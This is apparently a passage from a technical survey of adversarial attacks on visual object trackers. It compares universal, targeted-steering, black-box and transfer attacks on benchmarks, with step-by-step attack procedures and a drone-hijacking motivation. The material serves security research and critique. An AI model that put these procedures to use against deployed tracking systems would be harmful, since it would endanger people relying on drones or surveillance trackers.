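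Neither perturbation can do this alone. On GOT-10k, altering only the template reduced the overlap with the real target to 0.510, and adding only the patch reduced it to 0.714. In both cases the overlap with the fake target stayed at about 0.16, close to the 0.14 of an untrained perturbation. The patch normally lies on the background and leaves the real target's pixels unchanged, so the altered template has to both weaken the match with the real target and create a match with the patch.

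The attack penalises the size of the noise but sets no fixed budget ε, and the noise is fairly visible. The SSIM is 0.79 for the altered template and 0.56 for the altered area of the search region. These values are not directly comparable with FAN's 0.93, which is an average over whole search regions. The strength of the noise alone does not explain the effect, because a random pattern that looked similar lowered the overlap on GOT-10k only from 0.760 to 0.736. A less visible version spreads a change in brightness over the whole search region and limits the change in colour to the patch. This raises the patch's SSIM to 0.78 but lowers the overlap with the fake target from 0.840 to 0.682.

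### Do different templates make universal noise ineffective?

The universal targeted attack does not fully answer Guo and colleagues, because it changes the template and so removes some of the variation they had in mind. Another universal attack in *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* has the same limitation. It covers the whole search region with noise and, according to its formula, also alters the template. This attack lowered SiamFC++'s average overlap on GOT-10k from 0.76 to 0.09, further than the template perturbation and patch combined, but could not steer the tracker. A stricter test leaves the template clean and adds the same noise to every search region.

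Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Efficient Universal Shuffle Attack for Visual Object Tracking*. They shuffled a set of training videos 50 times, computed one perturbation from each ordering using a single random frame per video, and kept the perturbation with the highest total loss. The loss distorts the features of the search region, lowers every candidate's score, and shrinks and moves the predicted boxes. With a perturbation budget of 16, the attack lowered SiamRPN++'s precision on OTB100 from 90.5 to 32.7 per cent. Precision fell only to 50.0 per cent without the part of the loss that lowers the scores, and only to 51.2 per cent without the part that moves the boxes, so here too a combination works much better.

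Those figures may somewhat overstate how well the noise works on new videos. Liu and colleagues write that a tenth of the training videos supplied ten frames, which implies a pool of 100 videos, the same number as in OTB100, so they may have trained on the test videos. The perturbation made from only ten frames is a better guide, because at least 90 of the test videos would not have been used to make it, and it still lowered precision by 35 per cent.

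Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by training on 100 videos from other datasets. Their universal perturbation uses the same losses as RTAA, with a budget of 10. According to the text, training skips images on which the noise already works, but the published pseudocode reverses this condition. On OTB100, the universal noise lowered SiamRPN++'s precision from 90.5 to 53.0 per cent, while RTAA's per-frame noise lowered it to 3.3. The tracker lost the target completely after an average of 316 frames with the universal noise, compared with 34 under RTAA.

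In Nakka and Salzmann's 2022 experiments, by contrast, reusing one perturbation across videos did not weaken the attack. Their generator produced nearly the same pattern for any template, so they computed the noise once, from the first video of OTB100, and used it on all the others. Although the generator had been trained with a different version of the tracker, this noise lowered the precision of the MobileNet version of SiamRPN++ to 27.2 per cent, compared with 28.1 per cent for noise made from each video's own template.

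The difference in objectives may explain why Jia and colleagues' attack weakened so much when they made the noise universal. RTAA gives each box a false position that is shifted at random, and over many training videos these shifts point in all directions and largely cancel out. The shift loss always uses the same false location, which a single pattern can be trained to produce. Neither group tested this explanation, for example by training RTAA's universal noise with a fixed shift. Guo and colleagues' argument does not hold in general. Different templates can make universal noise weaker than noise made for a single frame, but a suitable objective can remove the need to know the template.

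### What remains to be done during tracking

The table compares the work that each attack requires. The victims and noise limits differ, so the precision figures are not a ranking.

| Attack | Once per video | For each frame | Victim | OTB100 precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAN, untargeted | – | 10 ms | SiamFC | 72 → 18 |
| CSA on search regions, ε = 8 | – | 8 ms | SiamRPN++ | 91 → 49.3 |
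| Reused noise with shift loss, ε = 8 | 8 ms | one addition | SiamRPN++ | 91 → 18.3 |
| Universal template noise and patch | one addition | one addition | SiamFC++ | 86.1 → 9.2 |
| Universal shuffle attack, ε = 16 | – | one addition | SiamRPN++ | 90.5 → 32.7 |
| Universal noise with RTAA's losses, ε = 10 | – | one addition | SiamRPN++ | 90.5 → 53.0 |

Over an average OTB100 video, FAN's generator would run for 5.9 seconds and CSA's for 4.7 seconds. Nakka and Salzmann's attack takes 8 milliseconds for the whole video, but the comparison in *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* lists this as the time per frame, which makes the attack look as slow as the other two.

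A generator can also slow a tracker by more than the generator's own running time. In Nakka and Salzmann's 2022 measurements, CSA on the template and search regions reduced the speed of SiamCAR, another Siamese tracker, from 71.6 to 15.6 frames a second. This added 50 milliseconds per frame, about six times the 8 milliseconds they had reported for the generator. Their universal noise reduced the speed by only about one frame a second. Jia and colleagues' universal noise also slowed SiamRPN++ by about one frame a second, to 74.1.

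An attacker with a recorded set of training videos therefore saves negligible time by using a universal perturbation instead of one per video. The practical difference is that per-video noise requires the template, so the attacker must wait until the user has marked the object and then read the resulting crop. The attacker can prepare universal noise for the search regions before that.

An attacker who precomputes the noise still has to work out where to put it. Noise that covers the whole search region has to line up with the tracker's current crop. The fake target also needs a position, which in the tests came from the real target's annotated position. An attacker on a live feed would have to find the target with a detector or a second tracker, which would take more computing than adding the patch.

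## Steering the tracker along a chosen path

Some attackers want to control where the tracker's predicted box goes. Guo and colleagues give the example of a drone that follows whatever its tracker reports. Breaking the tracking only sends the drone astray at random, but an attacker who controls the predicted box can make it fly a route the attacker chooses.

Let $c_t$ be the centre of the predicted box in frame $t$ and $p_t$ the point the attacker has chosen for that frame. Guo and colleagues define a targeted attack as one that achieves $c_t = p_t$ in every frame. Their untargeted attack only has to keep the predicted box from overlapping the one the tracker would choose on the clean frame. Exact equality is too strict for measurement, so Guo and colleagues allow an error of 20 pixels when they calculate success rates for targeted attacks. Liang and colleagues include the same tolerance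 in their definition. Published success rates are percentages of frames, so an attack with a rate of 75 per cent rarely achieves the formal goal for a whole video. The condition also ignores size, so a box that is far too large or too small still counts if its centre is on the path.

### SPARK's targeted objective

SPARK's targeted attack differs from its untargeted one only in the rival whose score it raises. In the untargeted attack, the rival can be any candidate clear of the reference box, so the attacker pushes up whichever one already scores highest. The targeted attack allows only candidates centred on $p_t$. Without the penalty on large increments, its objective is

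$$y_{\text{ref}} - \max_{\text{centre}(b_i)=p_t} y_i$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is again the score of the reference box. The tracker's corrections shift the candidates' centres by fractions of a pixel, so a program has to accept the nearest ones.

The targeted objective compares only two candidates, so it can be negative even when a candidate at a third location outscores both and the box goes there. That outcome would usually be a success for an untargeted attack. Guo and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they write that the objective is negative if and only if the box lands on the path.

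In SPARK's random paths, the points for consecutive frames are at most 10 pixels apart. As long as the box stays on such a path, the next point is close to the centre of the search region, so the window penalty helps the attacker.

The table shows SPARK's results as percentages of frames. "Off target" means the predicted centre was at least 20 pixels from the true one.

| Feature network and benchmark | Off target, no attack | Off target, untargeted attack | On the path, targeted attack |
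|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, OTB100 | 14.7 | 93.6 | 74.6 |
| MobileNetV2, OTB100 | 13.6 | 67.7 | 51.4 |
| ResNet-50, OTB100 | 12.2 | 42.0 | 23.8 |
| AlexNet, VOT2018 | 34.2 | 95.8 | 78.9 |
| MobileNetV2, VOT2018 | 30.7 | 86.2 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-50, VOT2018 | 27.2 | 81.5 | 39.5 |
| AlexNet, UAV123 | 23.1 | 66.7 | 54.8 |
| AlexNet, LaSOT | 56.5 | 94.7 | 48.9 |

In Guo and colleagues' results, the untargeted attack succeeds more often than the targeted one in every row, by 12 to 46 points, if untargeted success is measured as the share of frames off target. The paper reports the untargeted results as drops in precision, which can make steering look like the easier task. On LaSOT, the targeted success rate is 48.9 per cent and the untargeted drop is 38.2 points, but that drop could not have exceeded the tracker's original precision of 43.5 per cent.

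Low success rates also need to be compared with a baseline. A single FGSM step hardly disturbs these trackers, yet its success rate on OTB100 was between 7.7 and 7.9 per cent with all three networks. This is probably because the random path sometimes passes close to the real target, for instance at the start of the video. When Guo and colleagues applied SPARK's noise to a network other than the one they had computed it on, the success rate was 6.2 to 6.7 per cent. That is no better than the FGSM result, so the noise may not have steered the trackers at all, although they describe the result as limited transferability.

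### Steering with twelve prepared perturbations

SPARK needs new gradients in every frame. Nakka and Salzmann avoid this by preparing a small set of perturbations, each of which pushes the box in a different direction. Their generator receives the template plus an extra input channel, a mask that marks where the false box should appear. During training they place the mask at random points four cells from the centre of the search region and use the shift loss to make the tracker prefer that location. The attack then runs as follows:

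1. Before tracking starts, run the generator on the template 12 times, with the mask at 12 points around a circle. At 8 milliseconds each, this takes about 0.1 seconds.
2. In each frame, work out the direction from the tracker's last box to the next point on the path.
3. Add the perturbation whose direction is nearest to that one.

If the directions are evenly spaced, they are 30 degrees apart, so the nearest one is at most 15 degrees from the intended direction. With an error of 15 degrees, a four-cell step of 32 pixels ends about 8 pixels to one side of the intended line and 1 pixel short. These errors do not build up because the attacker chooses each new direction based on the box's actual position. To move at 45 degrees, for example, the attacker can alternate between the perturbations for 30 and 60 degrees.

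Step length is a greater difficulty. All 12 perturbations aim four cells from the centre, about half the width of a square target. Nakka and Salzmann's straight paths move 3 pixels horizontally and 3 vertically per frame, or 4.2 pixels along the path. If the target is 100 pixels wide, one perturbation moves the box by about 50 pixels, so a box that starts on the path overshoots the next point by about 46 pixels and then has to come back. Two successive boxes can both lie within 20 pixels of this path only if the step is shorter than 44 pixels, so the target must be less than about 88 pixels wide. For larger targets, at most every second frame could count as a success.

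This limit assumes that each perturbation moves the box exactly as far as intended and that the attacker perturbs every frame. Nakka and Salzmann do not report how far the boxes actually moved or how the results varied with target size.

Nakka and Salzmann (2022) used universal directional perturbations to steer the MobileNet version of SiamRPN++ on OTB100. They steered it along the object's real path shifted by 80 pixels on each axis, and varied the number of directions.

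| Directions | Largest angular error | Frames on the path (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 27.3 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 30.8 |
| 12 | 15° | 54.4 |
| 23 | 7.8° | 39.3 |

The angles alone do not explain these results. Going from 4 to 8 directions reduces angular error the most but improves results only a little, while going from 8 to 12 improves them a lot. Nakka and Salzmann say that results level off or decrease marginally beyond 12 directions, which is true of two other trackers they tested, but this one lost 15 points. They do not report the spread across repeated runs, so the pattern may be partly noise.

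### Straight paths and shifted paths

Nakka and Salzmann's main results are for SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 and a budget of 16. They averaged the results for straight paths over the four diagonal directions, and the results for shifted paths over four combinations of left or right with up or down.

| Benchmark | Straight path (%) | Real path shifted by 80 pixels on each axis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | 53.7 | 45.6 |
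| VOT2018 | 69.2 | 56.2 |
| UAV123 | 45.2 | 39.9 |

The paper's text gives 30.9 per cent for shifted paths on UAV123, but the four values in its table average 39.9 per cent. On the long videos of VOT2018-LT, the rates were about 35 and 25 per cent, with a shift of 150 pixels and a looser tolerance of 50.

VOT2018's usual restarts would cut off most of these paths, so the figures make sense only if the tracker ran without restarts. Liang and colleagues left the VOT benchmarks out of their path-accuracy tests because of this problem.

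Trackers are harder to steer along shifted paths on all four benchmarks, which may be because the real target can stay inside the search region. For a square target, the region extends about twice the target's width in each direction from the region's centre. If the target is more than 40 pixels wide, a box displaced by 80 pixels on each axis still has the real target's centre in its search region, so the false location has to outscore the real target in every frame. A straight path moves the box steadily away from the target. If a 64-pixel target stands still, its centre leaves the search region after 43 frames, and the false location then competes only with the background.

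A straight path can reach the edge of the picture well before the video ends. Starting from the middle of a picture 640 pixels wide and 480 high, a path that moves 3 pixels per frame along each axis reaches the top or bottom edge after 80 frames, while the average OTB100 video has 590. Nakka and Salzmann do not describe what happens once the path reaches the edge. If it stops there, a box that gets stuck at the edge counts as a success for the rest of the video, but if it continues outside the picture, the tracker may be unable to follow it.

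### Why steering is harder than losing the target

Once an untargeted attack makes the tracker lose its target, the tracker can stay off target for a long time. Suppose an attack moves the box as intended in 70 per cent of frames, and the tracker returns to its target in the rest. If each success moves the box four cells, five in a row take a stationary target out of the search region. On average, such a run is complete after about 17 frames. The target then stays lost, whatever the attack does afterwards, unless it re-enters the search region. If it doesn't, the box is off target for almost all of a 590-frame video.

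A targeted attack that is just as reliable keeps the box on the path in at most 70 per cent of frames. The true figure would be lower, because the box may need several frames to return to the path after each failure. A box that wanders at random would rarely be on the path, since a circle with a radius of 20 pixels covers only 0.4 per cent of a 640 by 480 pixel picture.

The measurements support this account. At a budget of 16, Nakka and Salzmann's untargeted attack left SiamRPN++ off target in 92 per cent of frames on OTB100, while the directional perturbations kept it on the chosen paths in about half. Guo and colleagues found a larger gap when they used SPARK on SiamDW, a family of Siamese trackers with deeper and wider feature networks. On one version, they got the tracker off target in 92.5 per cent of frames but onto the chosen path in only 29.4 per cent.

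Limiting the attacker's computation also weakens steering more than it weakens untargeted attacks. BIM, which starts from a clean image in each frame, nearly matched SPARK's untargeted damage to the AlexNet version on the same schedule of steps. In the targeted attack, it kept the box on the path in only 38.8 per cent of frames, compared with 74.6 per cent for SPARK. Two steps from a clean image often move the box off the object but seldom put it where the attacker wants, so the noise carried over from earlier frames matters more for steering.

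Missing information has a similar effect. When Guo and colleagues had to guess the template, SPARK did only a tenth less untargeted damage, but its targeted success rate fell from 74.6 to 50.6 per cent. Without access to the tracker's boxes, it did about a seventh less untargeted damage, and its targeted success rate fell to 46.2 per cent. An error in the assumed position of the search region shifts the false location away from where the attacker wants it, which matters much less in an untargeted attack because any wrong location will do.

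Steering is also more sensitive than an untargeted attack to the balance between losses. When Nakka and Salzmann (2022) raised the weight of the cooling loss from 0.1 to 100, the share of frames in which the attack steered the MobileNet version of SiamRPN++ fell from 54.4 to 0.7 per cent. With the same heavy weight, the untargeted attack still lowered the tracker's precision from 86.2 to 48.2 per cent. The heavy cooling loss apparently outweighs the loss that creates the false target, which the attack needs to steer the tracker.

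There is less evidence that steering requires stronger noise. The perturbations in Liang and colleagues' targeted attack were visibly stronger than those in their untargeted one. SPARK's mean perturbation on OTB100 was also about 30 per cent larger for steering than for an untargeted attack on the AlexNet version, but it was nearly the same for both attacks on the other two networks.

### Why success rates for different paths are not comparable

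SPARK's 74.6 per cent and the 53.7 per cent for directional perturbations do not show which method steers better, because the trackers differ. With ResNet-50, the network that Nakka and Salzmann attacked, SPARK reached only 23.8 per cent, but that comparison is also inconclusive because the paths differ. A path of random steps often doubles back, so it may return to a box that has lagged behind, while a straight path keeps moving away. However, a path that doubles back can also stay near the real target, which then remains in the search region as a competing match. Guo and colleagues illustrated a difficult case with such a path, a spiral that winds around the object for most of the video.

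With a tolerance of 20 pixels, ordinary tracking can count as success when the path runs close to the target, as with the Fast Attack Network's mirrored path. The 79.5 per cent in *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* is not comparable either, because that attack also alters the template and adds a fake target.

Nakka and Salzmann compare the targeted rate with the tracker's precision on clean video. On VOT2018, for example, the targeted rate is 69.2 per cent and the clean precision is 72.8 per cent. The targeted rate can exceed clean precision, because a tracker that tends to lose its target in cluttered scenes scores lower on clean video but may be easier to lead away. A fair comparison of two attacks would use the same tracker, budget and set of paths, and would also report how often an unattacked tracker comes within 20 pixels of those paths.

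### Is a false path harder to notice?

Nakka and Salzmann argue that an untargeted attack is easy to detect because the resulting track does not fit the scene, whereas a realistic false path could deceive a system unnoticed. This is plausible, since a program that monitors a tracker can look for sudden jumps, changes in box size and drops in the score, and the cooling-shrinking attack tends to change the box size and lower the score. A path that copies the real target's movement at a fixed distance has natural speed and turns, and the shift loss favours a high score and a normal size for the false box.

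However, success rates do not measure whether the track looks natural. A box that hops from one side of the path to the other scores the same as one that moves smoothly, as long as it stays within 20 pixels of the path. If each perturbation moves the box by half a target's width, the track could be quite jerky. A shifted path also begins at a straight-line distance of 113 pixels from the target, so the box has to cover most of that distance in the first few frames. SPARK's random paths are irregular by design.

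Neither Guo and colleagues nor Nakka and Salzmann tested whether a monitoring program or human observers would detect their attacks. A test would have to run the same detector on targeted and untargeted attacks and compare how many frames pass before it raises an alarm. The result would depend on what the detector checks. Movement checks might miss a path parallel to the real one, while a second tracker or an object detector could reveal that the box contains only background.

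### Targeted attacks since 2025

Recent attacks that add noise to the video mostly aim to make the tracker lose its target. The 2026 attack on AVTrack by Liang and colleagues builds on the usual objective of moving the predicted box as far as possible from the true one. *Saliency-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Visual Trackers* (2026) uses a text description to find regions that resemble the target and weakens the tracker's ability to distinguish the target from the background, so the box gradually drifts. These regions influence the drift, but the attacker does not choose the path.

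Researchers in neighbouring fields have paid more attention to controlling the predicted box. Gu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking*, tamper with the training data so that the attacker can later change the box's path, its size or both. *TSBA* (2026), also a targeted backdoor, works on Siamese and transformer trackers. *FlyTrap* (2025) uses a pattern printed on an umbrella to shrink the box, which makes a system following the target move closer to it, in some cases to half the original distance.

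The newer transformer trackers do not return a list of scored candidates, as Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues point out, so SPARK's targeted objective would need changes to work on them. An attacker with access to the gradients could instead minimise the distance between the predicted centre and the chosen point. This would also close the loophole in SPARK's objective that lets a third candidate win undetected.

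## Attacks without access to the tracker's gradients

An attacker without the target tracker's gradients can either query the target or transfer noise from another network, which requires no output from the target. Query attacks are harder on a tracker than on an image classifier. A tracker carries its last box from one frame to the next, and some trackers also update their model as they go, so the attacker has to reset the tracker after every trial. The attacker can do this with a closed program on their own machine, but not with a camera system that processes each frame once.

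### The IoU attack

In *IoU Attack*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2021) search for noise using only the boxes that the tracker predicts. The overlap between two boxes, also called intersection over union (IoU), falls gradually, so the attacker can use it to judge whether each small change to the image has helped. A classifier's label rarely reveals this because it stays the same until it suddenly flips.

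Let $B_t$ be the box that the tracker predicts on the clean version of frame $t$, $B_{t-1}$ the clean box from the previous frame, and $B$ the box it predicts on an altered image. The attack lowers the score

$$S = \lambda\,\text{overlap}(B, B_t) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{overlap}(B, B_{t-1})$$

where λ sets the balance between the two overlaps. The second term affects which way the box goes. Suppose the box is 100 pixels wide and the target has just moved 10 pixels to the right. Noise that pushes the box 20 pixels to either side of the target gives an overlap of 0.67 with $B_t$. A box on the right, ahead of the target, has an overlap of 0.54 with $B_{t-1}$, while one on the left has 0.82. With equal weights, the attack therefore prefers the box on the right. Without the second term, a box that merely stayed behind near its old position would score just as well.

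For each frame after the first, the attacker does the following:

1. Run the tracker on the clean frame and note its box. Make a copy $H$ of the frame with heavy uniform noise, on which the overlap is low.
2. Add a scaled version of the noise found for the previous frame to the clean frame.
3. Draw random noise patterns and keep those that leave the image as far from its starting point as before. These are tangential steps, which change the pattern of the noise but not its strength.
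4. Run the tracker on each resulting image and select the image $I'$ with the lowest $S$.
5. Move $I'$ a little towards $H$. This is the normal step, which makes the noise stronger. The attacker adjusts its size $\rho$ so that $S$ falls.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until $S$ is below a threshold or the noise reaches its maximum.

If $\psi(H, I')$ is the direction from $I'$ to $H$, the new image after each round is

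$$I_{k+1} = I' + \rho\,\psi(H, I')$$

The heavily disturbed frame $H$ only gives the search a direction. The search starts near the clean frame and stops once the overlap is low enough, so the final noise is meant to be much weaker than the noise in $H$.

The published pseudocode leaves it unclear how much noise carries over from one frame to the next. It overwrites the clean frame with the version that contains the inherited noise, then measures the new noise relative to that version. Taken literally, this means that only the noise added in the current frame carries over, not the total.

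The table shows results for three trackers. DiMP is a discriminative tracker, and LTMU is a long-term tracker with a component that decides when to update its model. Each cell lists the score without an attack, with random noise of the same strength, and under the attack.

| Tracker | Queries per frame | OTB100 success | VOT2018 EAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 21.2 | 0.695 / 0.631 / 0.499 | 0.413 / 0.301 / 0.129 |
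| DiMP | 31.4 | 0.671 / 0.659 / 0.592 | 0.427 / 0.363 / 0.248 |
| LTMU | 54.2 | 0.672 / 0.622 / 0.517 | 0.195 / 0.178 / 0.120 |

On OTB100, random noise alone accounts for a third of the damage to SiamRPN++. DiMP loses only 12 per cent of its success score on the same benchmark, although the attacker uses 50 per cent more queries than on SiamRPN++. On the long videos of VOT2018-LT, both trackers lose about 27 per cent of their F1 score.

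Linking frames adds little to the attack. On VOT2018, the EAO of SiamRPN++ under attack is 0.129 with both the second overlap term and the inherited noise, 0.134 without the inherited noise and 0.149 without the second overlap term. Most of the damage therefore comes from the search within each frame. Searching by trial and error finds much weaker noise than following gradients. The white-box attack RTAA, which uses gradients, reduces the success of SiamRPN++ to 0.038.

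The attack needs only one box per frame, so researchers have also run it on transformer trackers that return no list of candidates, such as MixFormer and ROMTrack.

### DIMBA: a search confined to the first frame

Yin, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *DIMBA*, use queries to find noise for only the first frame. They start with noise that is too strong and then reduce it, the reverse of the IoU attack.

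The attacker first prepares 30 heavily altered versions of the frame. Half use texture from the most eye-catching parts of other videos' first frames. The other half come from a random search with momentum that steps in whichever direction harms tracking most.

A small network trained by reinforcement learning then divides the frame into 16 by 16 patches and removes the noise from one patch at a time, choosing the patch that seems to matter least. It stops when the tracker recovers too much. This masking works because noise in a far corner of the frame has little effect. Finally, the attacker tests random changes to the remaining noise and uses only whether each result is better or worse to find a direction in which weaker noise still works.

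On OTB100, DIMBA does about as much damage as the IoU attack, although DIMBA changes only one frame and the IoU attack changes all the others. The table gives success in per cent. PrDiMP is a successor to DiMP, and TrTr is a transformer tracker.

| Tracker | No attack | Random noise | IoU attack | DIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | 69.6 | 65.2 | 49.6 | 48.1 |
| DaSiamRPN | 65.8 | 63.9 | 53.2 | 56.7 |
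| PrDiMP | 69.5 | 66.0 | 46.5 | 44.5 |
| TrTr | 71.5 | 68.3 | 56.3 | 54.2 |

Attacking without gradients requires stronger noise. DIMBA can change each pixel value by up to 64, a quarter of the full range. When Yin and colleagues cut this limit to 16, PrDiMP still had a success score of 58.7 per cent. In their experiments, the dual-attention attack, which also alters only the template but uses gradients, reduced PrDiMP's score to 28.1 per cent.

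Yin and colleagues present DIMBA as more efficient than the IoU attack, with an average of 43,295 queries on OTB100 compared with 81,460. The lower count alone does not show that DIMBA needs less computation, because the two counts may not measure the same thing. A query in the IoU attack processes one frame, but DIMBA's pseudocode judges each altered first frame by running the tracker over the video. If each DIMBA query is such a run, attacking an average OTB100 video would take almost four days at the 75 frames a second that SiamRPN++ reaches on an RTX 2080 Ti. That is implausibly long, so the counts may refer to something else.

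The advantage also disappears on VOT2018, where DIMBA used 98,792 queries and the IoU attack used 96,890. DIMBA has to repeat its search for the new template after each restart. It also requires the whole video in advance, because the attacker must see the tracking results before choosing the noise.

### Searching among smooth patterns

A random change to all 195,075 colour values of a search region is unlikely to be useful. *Universal Low-Frequency Noise Black-Box Attack on Visual Object Tracking* (Hou, Bao and colleagues, 2025) narrows the search to smooth patterns. The attack draws noise from the low frequencies of the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Keeping only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, for example, would leave about 3,000 values. The attacker also prepares mutually orthogonal patterns, so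 that one trial does not repeat part of another.

The attacker finds this method's noise by repeatedly querying the victim tracker, so despite the method's name, the noise is not a universal perturbation in the usual sense. The attacker needs neither a trained generator nor later frames of the video.

The method works on Siamese, discriminative and transformer trackers. GRM, the newest of the four victims below, is a transformer tracker from 2023.

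| Tracker | OTB100 success | OTB100 precision | VOT2018 failures | Time per frame: IoU attack | Time per frame: low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.695 → 0.163 | 0.905 → 0.191 | 1,247 | 150 ms | 128 ms |
| DiMP | 0.671 → 0.257 | 0.869 → 0.360 | 941 | 212 ms | 143 ms |
| TrTr | 0.683 → 0.160 | 0.887 → 0.219 | 1,428 | 611 ms | 156 ms |
| GRM | 0.701 → 0.165 | 0.908 → 0.226 | 1,607 | 649 ms | 134 ms |

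These results are far stronger than those of the original IoU attack, which caused 250 failures for SiamRPN++ on VOT2018 and 85 for DiMP. They also beat the white-box cooling-shrinking attack (CSA), which leaves SiamRPN++ with an OTB100 success of 0.324. Some of the advantage may come from stronger noise. The altered OTB100 frames have an SSIM of 0.85 to 0.88, so the changes are not negligible.

A faster version, which appears to generate its patterns in advance, takes 51 to 62 milliseconds per frame. It does less damage, reducing SiamRPN++ to an EAO of 0.077, compared with 0.020 for the slower version. Neither version meets the 33-millisecond deadline for live video.

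The attack is stronger when the attacker's hardware can run more queries. On a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer, it ran 35 queries and reduced the tracker's success score to 0.423. On a laptop with an RTX 3060, it ran 105 and reduced the score to 0.212.

### Transfer between Siamese trackers

Guo and colleagues tested whether SPARK's noise also works on trackers with the same design but a different feature network. The table shows how many percentage points the untargeted attack lowered precision on OTB100.

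| Noise computed on | AlexNet victim | MobileNetV2 victim | ResNet-50 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.9 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 | 54.1 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.5 | 16.1 | 29.8 |

SPARK noise that nearly disables the AlexNet tracker lowers the ResNet-50 tracker's score by only 2.0 points, less than a single FGSM step that uses the ResNet-50 tracker's gradients. Noise transfers best from the deepest network to MobileNetV2, where it is just over half as strong as on its source. Targeted attacks also transfer poorly, succeeding about 6.5 per cent of the time for every pair. Guo and colleagues suggest that SPARK takes too few steps per frame for its noise to generalise.

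Later papers use SPARK as the standard example of a transfer attack, but the success drop they report for it looks like a mistake. Jia and colleagues list drops of 6.6 points in success and 2.7 in precision for SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50. Both numbers appear in Guo and colleagues' results for noise computed on MobileNetV2, but there 6.6 is the success rate of the targeted attack, not a drop in the tracker's success score. *Towards Adaptive Meta-Gradient Adversarial Examples for Visual Tracking* repeats both numbers, and Hou and colleagues' comparison implies almost exactly the same drops. The precision figure is still fair evidence that SPARK transfers poorly, but SPARK is an easy baseline to beat because its designers did not build it for transfer.

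Noise from generators transfers much better to other trackers. Nakka and Salzmann trained their generator on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 and applied its noise to three other trackers, with a noise budget of 8. The table compares the EAO scores on VOT2018 under this noise and under CSA's search-region noise, which also comes from a generator trained on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50.

| Victim | No attack | CSA | Reused noise with shift loss |
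|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 (source) | 0.340 | 0.074 | 0.017 |
| SiamMask | 0.407 | 0.045 | 0.023 |
| SiamRPN++ with MobileNet | 0.398 | 0.066 | 0.028 |
| SiamFC | 0.211 | 0.210 | 0.200 |

SiamMask and the MobileNet version fail almost as completely as the source tracker, while the noise has little effect on SiamFC. CSA's noise is even slightly more harmful to the MobileNet version than to the tracker used to train its generator. On OTB100, it reduces their success to 28.1 and 34.8 per cent, respectively.

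The clearest comparison with SPARK is between ResNet-50 and MobileNet, a pair both studies tested. SPARK's noise lowers the MobileNet tracker's precision by 16.1 points, while CSA's lowers it by 41.4. Since the feature networks are the same, the difference must come largely from how the attacks make the noise. SPARK fits it to one frame with a few gradient steps. CSA's generator has to produce noise that works across thousands of videos, which probably favours weaknesses that several networks share over those specific to one.

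### Shared feature networks and shared output heads

Nakka and Salzmann suspect that SiamFC escapes because it has a different feature network and does not predict boxes from anchors. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations, since SiamFC differs from the source tracker in both respects. CSA's results on other trackers help. Yan and colleagues applied CSA's search-region noise to DaSiamRPN, which has the same type of head as SiamRPN++ but a shallow AlexNet feature network, and to DiMP with ResNet-50, which has the same kind of feature network as SiamRPN++ but finds the target differently.

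| Victim | Feature network | Output head | LaSOT success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ (source) | ResNet-50 | scored anchors | 0.496 → 0.180 |
| DaSiamRPN | AlexNet | scored anchors | 0.458 → 0.400 |
| DiMP | ResNet-50 | classifier trained online | 0.559 → 0.492 |

The two victim trackers lose only 12 to 13 per cent of their success, compared with 64 per cent for the source tracker, though Yan and colleagues call this good transferability. Sharing one component with the source is evidently not enough for CSA to transfer well.

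The feature network matters because the noise first has to change the features. ResNet-50 and MobileNet are both deep networks, and in SiamRPN++ they feed the same kind of head. AlexNet is shallower, and the version in DaSiamRPN omits padding, the border of extra values that deeper networks add around their feature maps. SPARK's results fit this explanation, since noise from ResNet-50 reduces the MobileNetV2 tracker's precision by twice as much as the AlexNet tracker's. But two feature networks with the same architecture can still respond to different patterns if they were trained for different tasks. This may partly explain why DiMP resists CSA despite using ResNet-50.

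The effect of the changed features depends on the tracker's head. SiamFC does not predict the size corrections that CSA's shrinking loss targets. DiMP locates the target with its online classifier before estimating the box, so noise trained to lower anchor scores affects it only indirectly.

Noise that contains its own false target seems less dependent on the tracker's head. Nakka and Salzmann (2022) report that the universal noise they computed on SiamRPN++ is highly effective on SiamBAN and SiamCAR, which predict boxes without anchors, and on DiMP and Ocean-online, which learn a filter for the target during the video. They credit the training method, which requires the same noise to work in every search region, but the object-like patch in the noise may also attract trackers of many designs. *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks*, which adds an explicit fake target,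 also reports good results across different trackers.

### Noise computed on image classifiers

An attacker may not need a tracker at all. The adaptive meta-gradient attack (AMGA), introduced in *Towards Adaptive Meta-Gradient Adversarial Examples for Visual Tracking*, computes its noise on ordinary image classifiers. It draws on eight of them, including AlexNet, VGG-19, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-152, and works in rounds:

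1. Choose several classifiers at random and set one of them aside.
2. Combine the class probabilities $p_i$ of the others in a weighted sum, $\sum_i \beta_i p_i(x)$. The weights $\beta_i$ sum to one, and the attack learns them as it goes.
3. Take several gradient-sign steps that raise the classification loss of the combination, with momentum from earlier steps.
4. Take a further step using the gradient of the classifier set aside in step 1.

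In the last step, the "meta" part, the noise has to work on a network that was not used to make it, just as it will have to work on the victim tracker. AMGA also randomly rescales and pads the image and slightly blurs the noise, so that the noise does not depend on fine details of one input.

The table shows each tracker's score before and after the attack. SeqTrack is a transformer tracker that predicts the box's coordinates one after another.

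| Tracker | OTB100 success | LaSOT success | GOT-10k average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamCAR | 0.673 → 0.533 | 0.457 → 0.224 | 0.568 → 0.419 |
| SiamRPN++ | 0.639 → 0.420 | 0.495 → 0.283 | 0.512 → 0.403 |
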